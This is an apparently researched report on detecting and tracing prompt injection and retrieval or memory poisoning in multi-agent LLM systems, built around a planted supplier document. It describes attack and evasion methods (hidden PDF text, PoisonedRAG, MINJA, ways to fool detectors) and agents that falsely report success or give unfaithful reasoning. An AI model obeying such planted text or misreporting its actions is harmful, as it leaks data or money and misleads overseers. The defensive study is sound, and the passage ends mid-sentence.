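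Checking each alarm with a second method can reduce false alarms. If that method had the same error rates as the detector and independent errors, about 9 true alarms and 4 false ones would remain. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because an unfamiliar supplier or an unusually long task could cause errors in both. In LumiMAS, the model that assigns categories removed about 60% of false alarms on average. If it did so for the web page attack without discarding any true alarms, it would reduce the 599 false alarms to about 240.

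How many false alarms a firm can tolerate depends on what happens after each alarm. If a person spends ten minutes on each one, the 209 alarms in the example take about 35 hours a month, which might be acceptable for agents that handle payments. Automatically blocking every flagged run would stop 200 legitimate jobs to prevent 9.5 attacks. It is therefore easier to justify using an anomaly score to choose which logs to read than using it to stop runs.

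### When the work changes

The false-alarm rate holds only while harmless runs resemble the ones the detector learned from. Suppose the firm gives its agents a new kind of job that makes up 5% of harmless runs, and the detector flags every run of that job. The other 95% still produce about 190 false alarms, but the new job adds 500, so the share of alarms that are real falls from 4.5% to 1.4%.

Solomon and colleagues found that they had to retrain LumiMAS after replacing a tool, but usually not after rewording a task while keeping its meaning similar. Training takes a little over an hour on an ordinary processor, but each round needs new runs that someone has good reason to consider harmless.

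That requirement is hard to meet if an attack has gone unnoticed. If D7 stays in the collection for three months and the firm then retrains its detector on runs from those months, e-mails to the archive become part of the normal pattern. This is a particular problem for TraceAegis because, by design, new runs can add to what it has learned about the order of tools but never remove anything. If an attacked run gets into the learning data, its order of calls remains acceptable. The conditions offer some protection, since the model that summarises them has instructions to keep those found in most runs and drop the outliers.

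An operator could train the detector on a fixed set of checked runs and add a new kind of job only after someone has reviewed examples of it. This would cause more false alarms after each change, but an attacker couldn't make an attack look normal by repeating it.

### Attacks that look like ordinary work

An outsider who knows that the firm counts e-mails can design an attack that doesn't add one. For example, the outsider could write in D7 that finance has moved to a new address and that the total and the copies should go there. The mail agent would then send one e-mail after one search, as it nearly always does. A detector could notice a difference only if it recorded recipients or attachments, and it would still need a way to distinguish the false address from a real change of address.

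The familiar-order runs in *TraceAegis* are partial evidence about this kind of attack. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis missed 2 of 150 runs for the clinic agent and 20 of 150 for the purchasing agent. With the smaller Gemma-3 27B, it missed 86 of the 150 purchasing runs, so the check on conditions depends heavily on the model that performs it. Liu and colleagues made these runs by slightly changing normal tasks and tool results. An attacker who could test texts against the detector might evade it more often.

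In another of SentinelAgent's e-mail attacks, a stranger asks what the user is doing. The responder checks the calendar and replies that the user is at dinner with his wife. The log shows a calendar check followed by a polite reply, as expected of the responder, whose instructions tell it to explain when the user isn't free. This is an attack, according to He and colleagues, because private information reached a stranger. A detector trained on the responder's past replies might classify this one as normal, particularly if earlier replies contained similar details.

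An attacker can also imitate log entries. In the Magentic-One case, a user asks the agents to process a text file. The published log shows that the file contains a Python script and what appears to be an invented conversation, in which an agent asks whether the script is safe and the user answers yes. The agents then run the script, which uploads a private file to a remote server. A detector that reads the log as continuous text could mistake the invented answer for the user's approval. If each entry has a reliable source label, ordinary code can trace the answer to the file.

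### High scores and innocent agents

The agent with the highest score is not necessarily the source of the attack. In the Norden run, the mail agent would score highest by the simple count, since it wrote to an outside address for only the third time in 1,001 runs, but it was carrying out the planner's order.

A better score measures how unusual each step was given the step before it. Suppose that in four of the 1,000 earlier runs, the search returned a document containing a request to send copies to an outside address. The research agent reported the request all four times, the planner ordered the copies twice, and the mail agent sent them both times. The mail agent never wrote to an outside address for any other reason.

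| Step | How often it happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns such a document | 4 of 1,000 runs | 8.0 |
| The research agent reports the request | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| The planner orders the copies | 2 of 4 | 1.0 |
| The mail agent sends them | 2 of 2 | 0 |

The scores add up to 9.0, the same as the score for an outside recipient, because the four probabilities multiply to 2/1,000. The conditional score moves nearly all of the surprise from the mail agent to the arrival of the document, where the attack began. It doesn't prove an attack, since a genuine notice from Norden would have produced the same numbers.

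The planner's remaining point doesn't measure fault either. If the planner had ordered the copies in all four earlier runs, its score would be zero, although a planner that always obeys such documents is more dangerous than one that obeys them half the time. The score compares an agent only with its own past behaviour, so it can't detect a constant weakness. Whether the planner should have obeyed depends on its instructions and the user's request, which a count of past behaviour doesn't include.

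A high score can therefore show which agent was exposed to something unusual or which one the consequences reached. The attribution step in LumiMAS goes further and looks for the first agent that introduced the abnormal behaviour. In the Norden run, it would probably name the research agent and leave out D7. SentinelAgent's report could include both, because it names the entry point and the weakness of each agent on the path.

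Whether the attacker controls an agent or only a document affects what the firm does next. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Pan, Liu and colleagues develop a graph-based method for detecting malicious agents. They criticise earlier methods for relying on coarse sentence-level information and for being hard to interpret. Removing a malicious agent makes sense if an attacker controls it. In the Norden system the attacker controls only a document, D7, and a replacement research agent would find it the next time a user asked about Norden's invoices.

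## Tracing instruction hijacking from one agent to another

The firm has to find D7 before it can remove it, and the agent that sent the copies never read D7. The attacker's sentence reached the mail agent in three steps:

1. The research agent summarised a search result in E4 without naming D7.
2. The planner received the summary as a report from the agent it had asked.
3. The planner turned the report into an order, which reached the mail agent as an ordinary task.

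Any mark identifying D7 as outside content would have disappeared at the first step, and the sentence gained the authority of each agent that repeated it.

### Hijacking the choice of the next agent

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) was an early demonstration of this problem. It tested several multi-agent frameworks, including Magentic-One, with malicious web content and files. The attacker wanted to run a program on the user's computer. An agent that reads web pages usually can't run programs itself, but the orchestrator can call another agent that can.

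With GPT-4o, the web attacks succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Ordinary prompt injections, the baseline, almost never worked. A developer who tested each agent only against those could have concluded that the system was safe. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current models.

The paper explains the attack as a confused deputy problem. The reading agent reports what it found, and the orchestrator uses its own authority to act on the report. Some agents noticed the danger and still reported success. An investigator who read only the final report in such a run would find no sign of trouble, so the log has to include the messages and tool calls that came before it.

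Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), a security firm's collection of demonstrations, describes the target of these attacks as "inter-agent control flow", the sequence of decisions about which agent acts next. Control-flow hijacking can leave a sign in the log, because the orchestrator may call an agent that the task didn't need. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the log shows a call to an agent that runs programs, that call is a good place to start investigating. The Norden attack leaves no such sign, because the planner needed the mail agent anyway and the attack only added a second e-mail to that agent's work.

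### Where summarising stops an instruction

When an attack fails, the outcome alone doesn't show which agent stopped it. The agent that summarised the page may have left out the planted instruction, or the last agent may have read it and refused. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes these cases by putting a unique code in each planted text and searching every tool call for it.

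In their relay test, one agent reads a web page and saves a summary in shared memory. A second agent reads the summary and e-mails a report. The attacker wants an additional e-mail sent to an outside address, so the attack and the user's task can both succeed. The code reached the first agent in every run. The table shows how often it got further, using counts from an earlier version by Wang alone (2026).

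| Model | Runs | Code in the summary | Code in an outgoing e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Every code included in the summary ended up in an outgoing e-mail. The second agent never stopped an attack in this test, so the models differed only in what they wrote into the summary. Wang and Zhang did not establish why the Claude models left the code out. Training, the agents' standing instructions and tool design are all possible causes.

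The code is also an imperfect stand-in for the instruction. If a summary omitted the code but still asked for an e-mail to the outside address, this method would count the instruction as stopped. Wang and Zhang describe the Claude summaries as free of the attack, but the counts show only that the code was missing.

A smaller experiment used PDF documents, and the two agents sometimes ran on different models. Each row of the next table covers three runs in which the attacker added visible text to the document.

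| Agent that writes the summary | Agent that reads it and sends the report | Code in the summary | Code in an outgoing e-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-4o mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

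Claude Haiku kept the code out of its own summaries, but when another model had written the summary, it acted on the code in two of three runs. This may be because the model examines a document more critically than a message from another agent. Three runs are very weak evidence, and the 95% interval for the underlying rate is 21% to 94%.

GPT-4o mini acted on the instruction in summaries written by DeepSeek, but not in summaries it wrote itself. Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o mini paraphrased it into something less like a command, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, an investigator would need the exact text of each summary to understand why one relay succeeded and another failed.

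In other PDF runs, the attacker hid the text by making it tiny and white. A person who opened the document would not see it, but the software that extracts text for the agent would still extract it. An investigator who checks only how a document looks could therefore rule out the actual injection source. With GPT-4o mini in both roles, the attack succeeded in one of three runs with hidden text and in none with visible text.

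Wang and Zhang recommend using a resistant model wherever agents write to shared memory. Their results support this for the attack they tested, an undisguised command inserted into one kind of task. A summary is supposed to leave out irrelevant text, and a command to write to a stranger is usually irrelevant. The sentence in D7 would be harder to leave out, because a supplier's rule about invoices seems relevant to a request for that supplier's invoices.

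A keyword filter on the shared memory stopped every attack in the PDF runs but none of the attacks on GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek in the web page relay, even though the first agent writes to memory in both tests. Wang and Zhang point out that the filter can't catch text that was in memory before the run began, but this doesn't explain its failure in the web page relay.

### Two agents that read the same document

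The order of events can suggest that one agent passed an instruction to another when it did not. In an experiment in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.1 saved notes to a shared memory after reading a malicious document. A second agent, based on GPT-4o, later carried out the attack in 50% of 80 runs. The first agent had not passed on the attacker's instruction, although the sequence suggests that it had.

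However, because of a fault in the memory tool, the first agent had saved only the name of an entry, without the attacker's text. The malicious document was still in a collection that both agents could search. The paper therefore concludes that the second agent most likely retrieved the document itself, and does not claim a transfer through memory.

To show that an instruction passed from one agent to another, an investigator needs the text of the message between them and a record of everything else the receiving agent read. The Norden log has both, if it is complete. E4 contains the archive sentence, and the planner did not run its own search before E5. If the planner had also searched the collection and received D7, the log would show two routes to the same order, and replacing the research agent would close only one of them.

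### Traces that a relay leaves in the log

Wang and Zhang looked for signs of these attacks that don't depend on a secret code. One of the simplest was the number of outgoing e-mails. GPT-4o mini sent 1.26 on average in runs where the attack succeeded and 0.57 in clean runs. The same sign appears in the Norden run, where the user asked for one e-mail and the mail agent sent two.

The delay between reading the planted text and acting on it varied more. GPT-4o mini usually acted in the next step. DeepSeek mostly acted within two or three steps, but in some runs it finished the user's task first and acted up to 12 steps later. A monitor that checks only the next few steps would miss these cases, but an investigator with the complete log could still find them.

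Wang and Zhang also measured how much the wording of each step differed from that of the user's task, with higher scores meaning fewer shared words. In one set of GPT-4o mini runs, the legitimate e-mail scored 0.747 and the harmful one 0.868. The score rose only with the harmful e-mail itself, so it could not have given advance warning. It was also a weak sign of an attack in the two-agent relay, where the last step scored only 0.052 higher in attacked runs than in clean ones. In runs where the attacker had planted the text in memory beforehand, the difference was 0.348.

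A classifier that combined 21 such features reached an AUC of 0.853, but it had partly learned to recognise which model was running. When Wang and Zhang tested it on a type of attack absent from its training data, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.57, about the level of chance.

Tracing the text worked better. For each outgoing argument, a program looked for earlier tool results that shared at least three words or codes with it, or that covered at least a fifth of it. The program found the correct path in all 22 compromised runs that Wang and Zhang checked. They say these were all the compromised runs with text attacks, but Wang's results by scenario add up to 49 successful attacks, so it isn't clear how they selected the 22. The attack texts also contained a unique code, which made matching easier than it would be in most real attacks.

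Even a perfect match may not distinguish a harmful action from a requested one. In one type of run, the program traced both the requested e-mail and the harmful one to the same memory record. Both traces were correct because the record contained the user's research notes as well as the planted instruction. To tell the two e-mails apart, an investigator has to know what the user authorised.

### Following unauthorised steps back to D7

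*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) combines tracing with a check against the user's request. In one example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a repository. Text on the download page leads the agent to register the attacker's access key, read the user's e-mail, verify an account and clear its own working memory. The agent also finishes the upload, so harmful and legitimate calls alternate in the log.

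Suppose an investigator first notices the agent's call to clear its memory. The call has no arguments, so a graph that connects calls only through shared data can't link it to the access key. AgentTracer connects the calls through the agent's written reasoning, where the agent may have explained why it made each one.

The Norden log contains no written reasoning, so to illustrate the method, suppose that a single agent did the whole job and received D7 at E3. Suppose also that, before E7, it wrote that D7 required copies of all invoices, so it would send them to the archive.

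AgentTracer starts from a tool call already identified as suspicious, in this case E7. It searches the full history for calls with the same operation and target, then keeps only the part of the log between the preceding user request and that call. If several calls match, it examines the latest first. It discards failed calls because, for example, an e-mail that was never sent can't be a completed step of the attack. For the Norden run, this leaves E1 to E7.

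A language model then turns the reasoning before each call into a record of the form

r = ⟨S, A, T⟩,

where S is the set of things the decision relied on, A is the intended operation and T is the set of expected results. For E7, S contains D7, A is "send an e-mail", and T contains the e-mail with the copies.

AgentTracer builds a graph from these records, whose nodes are the user's request and the objects that successful tool calls retrieved, created or changed. If a decision matches a successful call, AgentTracer draws an edge from each item in S to each item in T. In our example, the search adds an edge from the user's request to D7, E6 adds an edge from the request to the e-mail for finance, and E7 adds an edge from D7 to the e-mail for the archive. AgentTracer labels D7 as an external resource because it came from outside.

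AgentTracer next works out what the request authorises. Users rarely list every necessary action in a request, so AgentTracer combines it with a knowledge base about 11 classes of operation, such as reading, deleting and sending. For each class, the knowledge base describes which actions may come first, what the agent may do if something fails, which targets are allowed and which conditions to check. AgentTracer would derive two steps from the Norden request, calculating the total and sending it to finance. Searching for the invoices and reading them would count as permitted preparation for calculating the total.

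AgentTracer compares each decision with these steps in three ways. The table shows the likely results of comparing each of the two e-mails with the step "send the total to finance".

| Check | E6 | E7 |
|---|---|---|
| Action: does the step permit sending? | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Target: is the recipient authorised? | Satisfied | Violated |
| Constraint: is this the content that the user asked to send? | Satisfied | Violated |

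A single violation makes a decision misaligned with a step, but the decision still counts as aligned if it fits another step of the request. E7 doesn't fit the other step either, because calculating a total doesn't involve writing to an outside address. AgentTracer therefore marks the edge from D7 to the archive e-mail as misaligned.

Finally, AgentTracer starts from that e-mail and follows misaligned edges backwards. The only one leads to D7, and the path ends there because the search that returned D7 was authorised. Since D7 is an external resource, AgentTracer reports an injection, with D7 as the injection source and E3 as the injection point. If the path had ended at the user's request or at something the agent had created, it would not have reported one, because the agent might have misunderstood its task.

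This procedure also gives the right answer in the second Norden run, where the user asks for copies to go to the archive. E7 is aligned in that run because the recipient and content fit the request, even though the text of D7 is the same.

Requests that tell an agent to follow a document are harder to handle, as they were for AgentArmor. AgentTracer lets such a document determine only what the user delegated to it. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the file can determine the payee and amount but can't add new tasks. If the user asks the agent to configure a system according to a manual, the manual can also determine the steps. An attacker who can edit the manual may therefore be able to add a harmful step that looks like part of the configuration.

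### Tests on logs of successful attacks

Yao and colleagues produced logs by running attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, and kept only those that succeeded. They marked the suspicious call, the injection point and the harmful calls by hand. They then mixed these logs with five months of ordinary ones, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. An attack involved about three harmful calls on average, so ordinary calls outnumbered those of an average attack by about 3,000 to one.

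The main test used 300 attack logs from each benchmark. AgentTracer recognised 97.3% of the attacks and found the exact injection point in 94.17%. The paths it returned had an average precision of 93.56% and covered, on average, about 90% of the attack's calls.

A second test compared AgentTracer with seven alternatives on 100 attack chains. Two were general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, which searched the logs directly. The other five were published methods: Agent-BOM, NeuroTaint, AuthGraph, AgentArmor and ARGUS. Every method that needed a language model used DeepSeek V4 Flash.

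| Method | Attacks recognised | Correct injection point | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 93% | 70% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw | 89% | 69% | 44.8% | 50.2% |
| Agent-BOM | 52% | 43% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| NeuroTaint | 98% | 40% | 48.0% | 91.4% |
| AuthGraph | 100% | 68% | 88.3% | 75.4% |
| AgentArmor | 99% | 76% | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| ARGUS | 95% | 70% | 80.3% | 66.8% |
| AgentTracer | 98% | 94% | 88.1% | 93.2% |

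The first column isn't very informative, because a program that labeled everything an attack would score 100%. Finding the injection point is a better test, and AgentTracer's lead of 18 percentage points over AgentArmor is unlikely to be due to chance. AgentArmor found more of the harmful calls, but nearly half of the calls it returned were unrelated to the attack.

The comparison may still underestimate the alternatives. Some of their developers had not released complete code, so Yao and colleagues rebuilt those methods from the published descriptions. Some of the methods were also designed for a different purpose. AgentArmor, for example, decides whether to block a step while the agent is running. NeuroTaint found only 40% of the injection points here, although it did well in its designers' own test. The difference could come from the task, the data or the rebuilt code.

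Yao and colleagues also removed parts of AgentTracer and tested it on another 100 chains. The complete system found 91% of the injection points. This fell to 74% when they replaced the graph with one that only connected each call to the next. It fell to 64% when a language model judged each step directly against the user's request, without the detailed list of authorised steps. The check against the request therefore contributed at least as much as the graph.

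The 9,000 ordinary calls had less effect than one might expect from so many, because AgentTracer uses the operation and target of the suspicious call to discard most of the history before it builds a graph. When a language model chose the relevant part of the full history instead, it still found 89% of the injection points but used 31% more time and 51% more tokens.

### Before anyone has found a suspicious call

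All these attacks had succeeded, and AgentTracer received the suspicious call at the start of every case. The results therefore apply to an investigator who has already found E7 and wants to know where it came from. They don't show whether AgentTracer could find E7 among thousands of ordinary e-mails.

Yao and colleagues also don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly trace an injection to a harmless document, because they did not run the backward search on their 100 logs without attacks. They did test the check against the user's request on these logs, which gave 394 edges. A manual review found that 25 of the flagged edges were real departures from the request, made without any injection. AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of the other 369 edges, or 3.5%.

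Yao and colleagues argue that one wrong edge will rarely cause a false report, because AgentTracer also requires a path from an external resource to the suspicious call. In the Norden run, however, that path is a single edge. If D7 were genuine and a request did authorise the copies, misreading that request would be enough for AgentTracer to blame D7.

The 25 real departures matter because AgentTracer could mistake such errors for attacks. If an agent reads an outside document and then makes a mistake of its own, its reasoning may mention the document, and AgentTracer could then connect the two. Yao and colleagues observed that such departures sometimes add extra branches to the graph, which is one reason AgentTracer starts from a particular call and ignores branches that don't lead to it.

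### Can an investigator trust the written reasoning?

The graph depends on what the agent wrote about its decisions. This text can be useful evidence because it may be the only record connecting two calls that share no data. But, like an agent's citations, it may not describe what led to the action.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). In one of its experiments, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. This made the models more likely to choose A for a new question, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern. The models are old, but the experiment shows that a plausible explanation can omit an important cause. The agents in the simulated bank study by Yun and colleagues similarly gave incomplete lists of inputs.

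AgentTracer uses a decision only if it matches a successful tool call, so it ignores an e-mail that the agent planned but never sent. But it doesn't verify the agent's stated reason for the call. Suppose that before E7, the agent in our example had written that the user's request for invoices required it to archive copies. The e-mail would still be misaligned, because the recipient isn't in the request. But S would contain the user's request instead of D7, so the path would end at the request and AgentTracer would treat E7 as the agent's own mistake. The investigator would know that E7 was unauthorised but would leave D7 in the collection.

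An attacker might be able to cause this kind of error. Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the log, which is reasonable if the operator protects it. But the planted text can influence what the agent writes, so an unaltered log can still contain a misleading explanation. For example, an outsider could add a sentence to D7 to make the agent give the user's request as its reason. The published tests used attacks from existing benchmarks, so they don't measure how well AgentTracer would work against an attacker who targets it.

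Searching for the archive address would help here, because the address appears in D7 and not in E1, whatever reason the agent gives. If the agent cites the user's request as its reason, the investigator has found a contradiction worth examining. The search couldn't help with the call that clears an agent's memory, because that call has no arguments to look for.

Some logs contain no written reasoning. The test with the simpler graph, which uses only the order of the calls, gives a rough idea of how much coverage is lost without it. Coverage fell from about 90% to 59%, so an investigator with such a log might find the injection point but miss much of the damage.

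### From a document to the agents that passed it on

AgentTracer identifies a document, a log entry and a list of tool calls, but not an agent. Its graph has no nodes for agents. Yao and colleagues report no test on a multi-agent system, and the logs appear to come from single agents, so each log would have only one agent to identify.

In the real Norden system, analysing each agent separately would miss the attack. The mail agent's log begins with the planner's order in E5, which asks for an e-mail to the archive. If AgentTracer treated that order as the user's request, E7 would count as authorised. The research agent's log contains only a permitted search and a report. The planner's log contains the order, but if the system records orders as messages rather than tool calls, AgentTracer would have nothing to check there.

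An investigator would need to extend the method in three ways. Every entry would need a reliable label for the agent that produced it. Messages such as E4 and E5 would have to become nodes in the graph, so that a path could run from D7 through both of them to E7. The method would also have to check each agent's action against both the user's original request in E1 and the task that agent received. E7 fits the planner's order but not the user's request, and E5 doesn't fit the user's request either. Checking both entries against E1 would identify the planner as the first agent to order something the user had not authorised.

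The same graph would show that the research agent passed the sentence on in E4, though not whether that was a mistake.

Yao and colleagues describe an extension that could serve as a model for joining the agents' logs. In some attacks, an agent saves the attacker's text in one session and acts on it in a later one. When the backward path ends at a saved note, AgentTracer can find the earlier call that created the note, build a graph for that session and connect the two graphs. In an exploratory test on 45 such cases, it found more than 85% of the injection points. Yao and colleagues consider the sample too small for a general conclusion and leave the test out of their main results.

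The method could follow messages between agents instead of the saved note. When the path from E7 ends at the planner's order, E5, the method would look up who wrote it, continue in the planner's part of the log, and repeat this at E4. This would work only if the written reasoning links each message to the previous one. The research agent in the Norden run reported the archive rule without naming D7, so an investigator might have to make the last link by comparing the text of E4 with the search result at E3.

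## Retrieval poisoning and tests of causal influence

AgentTracer looks for actions that the user's request doesn't cover, but retrieval poisoning doesn't have to produce one. In a variant of the Norden run, the user asks the planner to pay Norden's open invoices (E1). The research agent's search returns D7 (E3), which now gives the outsider's bank account number as Norden's and contains no instruction. The research agent reports the total and the account number (E4), the planner tells a payment agent to pay (E5), and the payment agent sends the money (E6).

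Every agent has done its job. The user wanted Norden paid and left the agents to find the account, so comparing E6 with E1 would reveal nothing wrong. A detector trained on past runs could flag the payment only if it kept a list of the accounts the firm had paid before. The firm will probably first learn of the problem when Norden asks why it hasn't been paid.

### Stored, retrieved, used and decisive

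An investigator who suspects D7 has to establish four facts, and the log is better evidence for some of them than for others.

| Fact | Meaning for D7 | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The collection contained D7 before the run. | Indirect. The search could not have returned D7 otherwise, but only the collection's own records can show who added it and when. |
| Retrieved | The search put D7 into the research agent's context. | Direct, at E3, if the operator kept the text of the results. |
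| Used | Content from D7 reached the payment. | Nearly direct, because the same account number appears in D7, E4, E5 and E6. |
| Decisive | Without D7, the money would have gone elsewhere. | None. |

A search often returns documents that the agent then ignores, so retrieving D7 doesn't prove that the agent used it. Even if the agent did use D7, the document may not have been decisive, since another might contain the same number. D7 could also be decisive without supplying any of the text in the payment. For example, if it said only that Norden had closed its main account, the agents might pay into an old account listed on a genuine invoice. A matching number therefore meets the occurrence grade of evidence, but showing that D7 was decisive requires evidence of influence.

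### How a planted text gets into the results

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from retrieved texts. The search software typically turns the question and every stored text into vectors and returns the K texts whose vectors are closest to the question's. An attacker therefore has to write a text that the software will return and the model will base its answer on.

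PoisonedRAG, an early attack on such systems, uses one passage to get the attacker's text retrieved and another to make the victim's model give a chosen answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. An attacker who knows nothing about the search software begins the text with the question that users are likely to ask. An attacker who knows the software can adjust this opening until its vector is as close as possible to the question's. A language model then writes the second passage. In the Norden case, the outsider could begin D7 with "What is Norden's bank account number?" and continue with an official-looking notice.

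*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested the PoisonedRAG attack on five collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with GPT-4o mini answering the questions. With five planted texts per question, the version that needs no knowledge of the search software produced the attacker's answer for 86% to 98% of the questions. However, the system retrieved only five texts at a time, so the planted texts could fill every place. A single planted text would have to compete with genuine documents.

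AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied poisoning to agents by planting entries in their long-term memory or knowledge base that steer later decisions. Zhang and Xin's team adapted it to make a question-answering system refuse to answer, which worked for 89% to 93% of the questions. These rates don't show how well AgentPoison controls an agent's tool calls.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

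The same team built RAGForensics, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the first system for tracing a wrong answer to the poisoned texts behind it. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported:

1. Retrieve the K texts closest to the question.
2. Ask a language model, for each text, whether it tries to induce an answer consistent with the reported one, regardless of whether that answer is true.
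3. Set aside the texts for which the model says yes, and retrieve again.
4. Stop when K texts have passed as harmless.

The repetition matters because deleting five poisoned texts could bring a sixth into the results. In tests on three collections and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. An investigation with K = 5 ends only after it has judged five texts harmless, so at the 2.7% rate it would wrongly delete about one harmless text per seven investigations.

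One alternative in this test was to ask the answering model which texts it had used. This method missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG's texts, which is further evidence that a model's own citations are incomplete.

The investigator deletes the flagged texts and asks the original question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, it probably learned that answer in training, and the planted texts were not needed to produce it.

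RAGForensics also stayed above 96% accuracy when the attacker tried to deceive it, either by adding a sentence claiming that the text would induce the correct answer or by putting the correct answer into the text itself. Five months later, the same team's *Who Taught the Lie?* reported that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the text and the wrong answer. The earlier tests had apparently covered only mild disguises.

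Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed RAGOrigin, which relies less on one model's reading of a text. It ranks the collection by closeness to the question and divides the ranking into groups of K texts. It then gives the answering model each group separately, starting from the top, until half of the groups tried have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. With K = 5, if the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, the search stops after 20 texts. The search continues past the top five texts because an attacker's less successful texts may rank there, and they could cause the wrong answer once someone deletes the higher-ranked ones.

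RAGOrigin gives each of these texts a score,

RS = (ES + SC + GC) / 3,

where ES is the closeness of the text's vector to the question's, SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin first puts the three measures on a common scale. A clustering algorithm then divides the scores into two groups, and RAGOrigin labels the higher group poisoned. This removes the need to choose a threshold, but the algorithm produces a higher group even if nobody has planted anything, so the investigator needs a separate reason to suspect poisoning. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 15 attacks and seven collections.

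Both systems depend on someone noticing the wrong answer. The firm might not notice the false account for weeks, and D7 could divert other payments in the meantime. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a method that looks for the words in a retrieved text that would determine the answer, without needing a report of what the attacker wanted. In the paper's own comparison, the method detected poisoned texts better than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

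The outsider might also change one line in a genuine invoice instead of planting a new document. Deleting the invoice would then also delete real information. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which narrows the search to a stretch of characters. It records everything the model received in the original run, then masks suspicious stretches one at a time and asks the question again. In the paper's tests on two collections, five kinds of attack and six models, it had the best balance between finding the planted words and leaving the surrounding text unflagged.

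None of these methods establishes that a text is malicious. If a Norden clerk had mistyped the account number on a genuine invoice, RAGForensics could flag that invoice just as it would D7. The methods also address systems that answer a question in one step. The payment run has several steps, so an investigator would first trace the account number from E6 back to E4 with an exact search, then use one of these methods on the documents behind E4.

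### Poison that waits in memory

Suppose a user asks for an updated list of suppliers in March. The research agent reads D7 and saves a note with the account number it lists for Norden. In April another user asks the agents to pay Norden, and the research agent finds the note without searching the document collection. The April log contains the false number but not D7, and the note appears to be the firm's own work. Someone may also have deleted D7 by then.

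MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, plants false memories through ordinary questions to the agent, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to its documents or memory. If several users share an agent's memory, one of them could plant false memories that the agent retrieves for the others.

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent designs with the same language model, Qwen2.5-32B, so that differences would come from the design. Retrieval poisoning caused a security break in 47% of runs on average. A break could be an unauthorised action, a corrupted goal or memory, or a wrong answer linked in the log to the planted text. Turning off persistent memory in two of the designs reduced breaks from retrieval poisoning and from manipulated plans by up to 35%. Memory therefore seems to carry some of the damage forward, but planted text still caused breaks without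 it.

To trace the April payment back to D7, an investigator needs a record of where the note came from. AgentTracer looks for the earlier call that created the note. Cai, Wen and colleagues designed NeuroTaint to follow outside content through a finished log. When the agent saves something it has read as a note, NeuroTaint adds a source label to the note's metadata and saves its graph of the session. It restores the label when a later session retrieves the note. NeuroTaint runs its check when the agent makes a sensitive call, such as the payment. Retrieval alone doesn't raise an alarm, because agents use old notes all the time.

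NeuroTaint then compares the labelled source with the call's arguments in up to four ways:

- **Code:** does a unique code that NeuroTaint added to the source appear in the call?
- **Shared text:** does enough of the source's wording appear in the same order?
- **Meaning:** are the vectors of the two texts close?
- **Fragments:** is any small part of the source close in meaning to the call?

The comparison by fragments is meant for long documents, because one false sentence hardly changes the vector of a 20-page contract but dominates the vector of its paragraph. The codes and the labels on notes are useful only to an operator who installed NeuroTaint before the attack.

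In the test with 400 invented scenarios, NeuroTaint found all 75 flows that could be detected from a code, shared text or fragments, and 75 of the 85 that required comparing meaning. It missed two of the 30 flows in the second group that crossed sessions or agents. Most of the other eight misses involved content that agents had paraphrased several times. Most of its 16 false alarms were calls on the same topic as the source, or calls whose content the model could have known anyway.

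Shared text would be enough to trace the false account number, since account numbers are normally copied exactly. But a genuine number would produce the same match. NeuroTaint reports that outside content reached the payment, but does not determine whether this was harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, it correctly dismissed all 16 false alarms but also dismissed eight real flows.

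### The counterfactual test

An investigator can use a counterfactual test to find out whether D7 was decisive, replaying the run with and without it. Suppose the search at E3 also returned a genuine invoice with Norden's real account number, so the agents could have paid correctly without D7. The investigator runs 20 replays with D7 in the results and 20 without it.

| Condition | Replays | Payments to the false account |
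|---|---|---|
| With D7 | 20 | 18 |
| Without D7 | 20 | 1 |

The estimated effect of D7 is the difference between the two rates:

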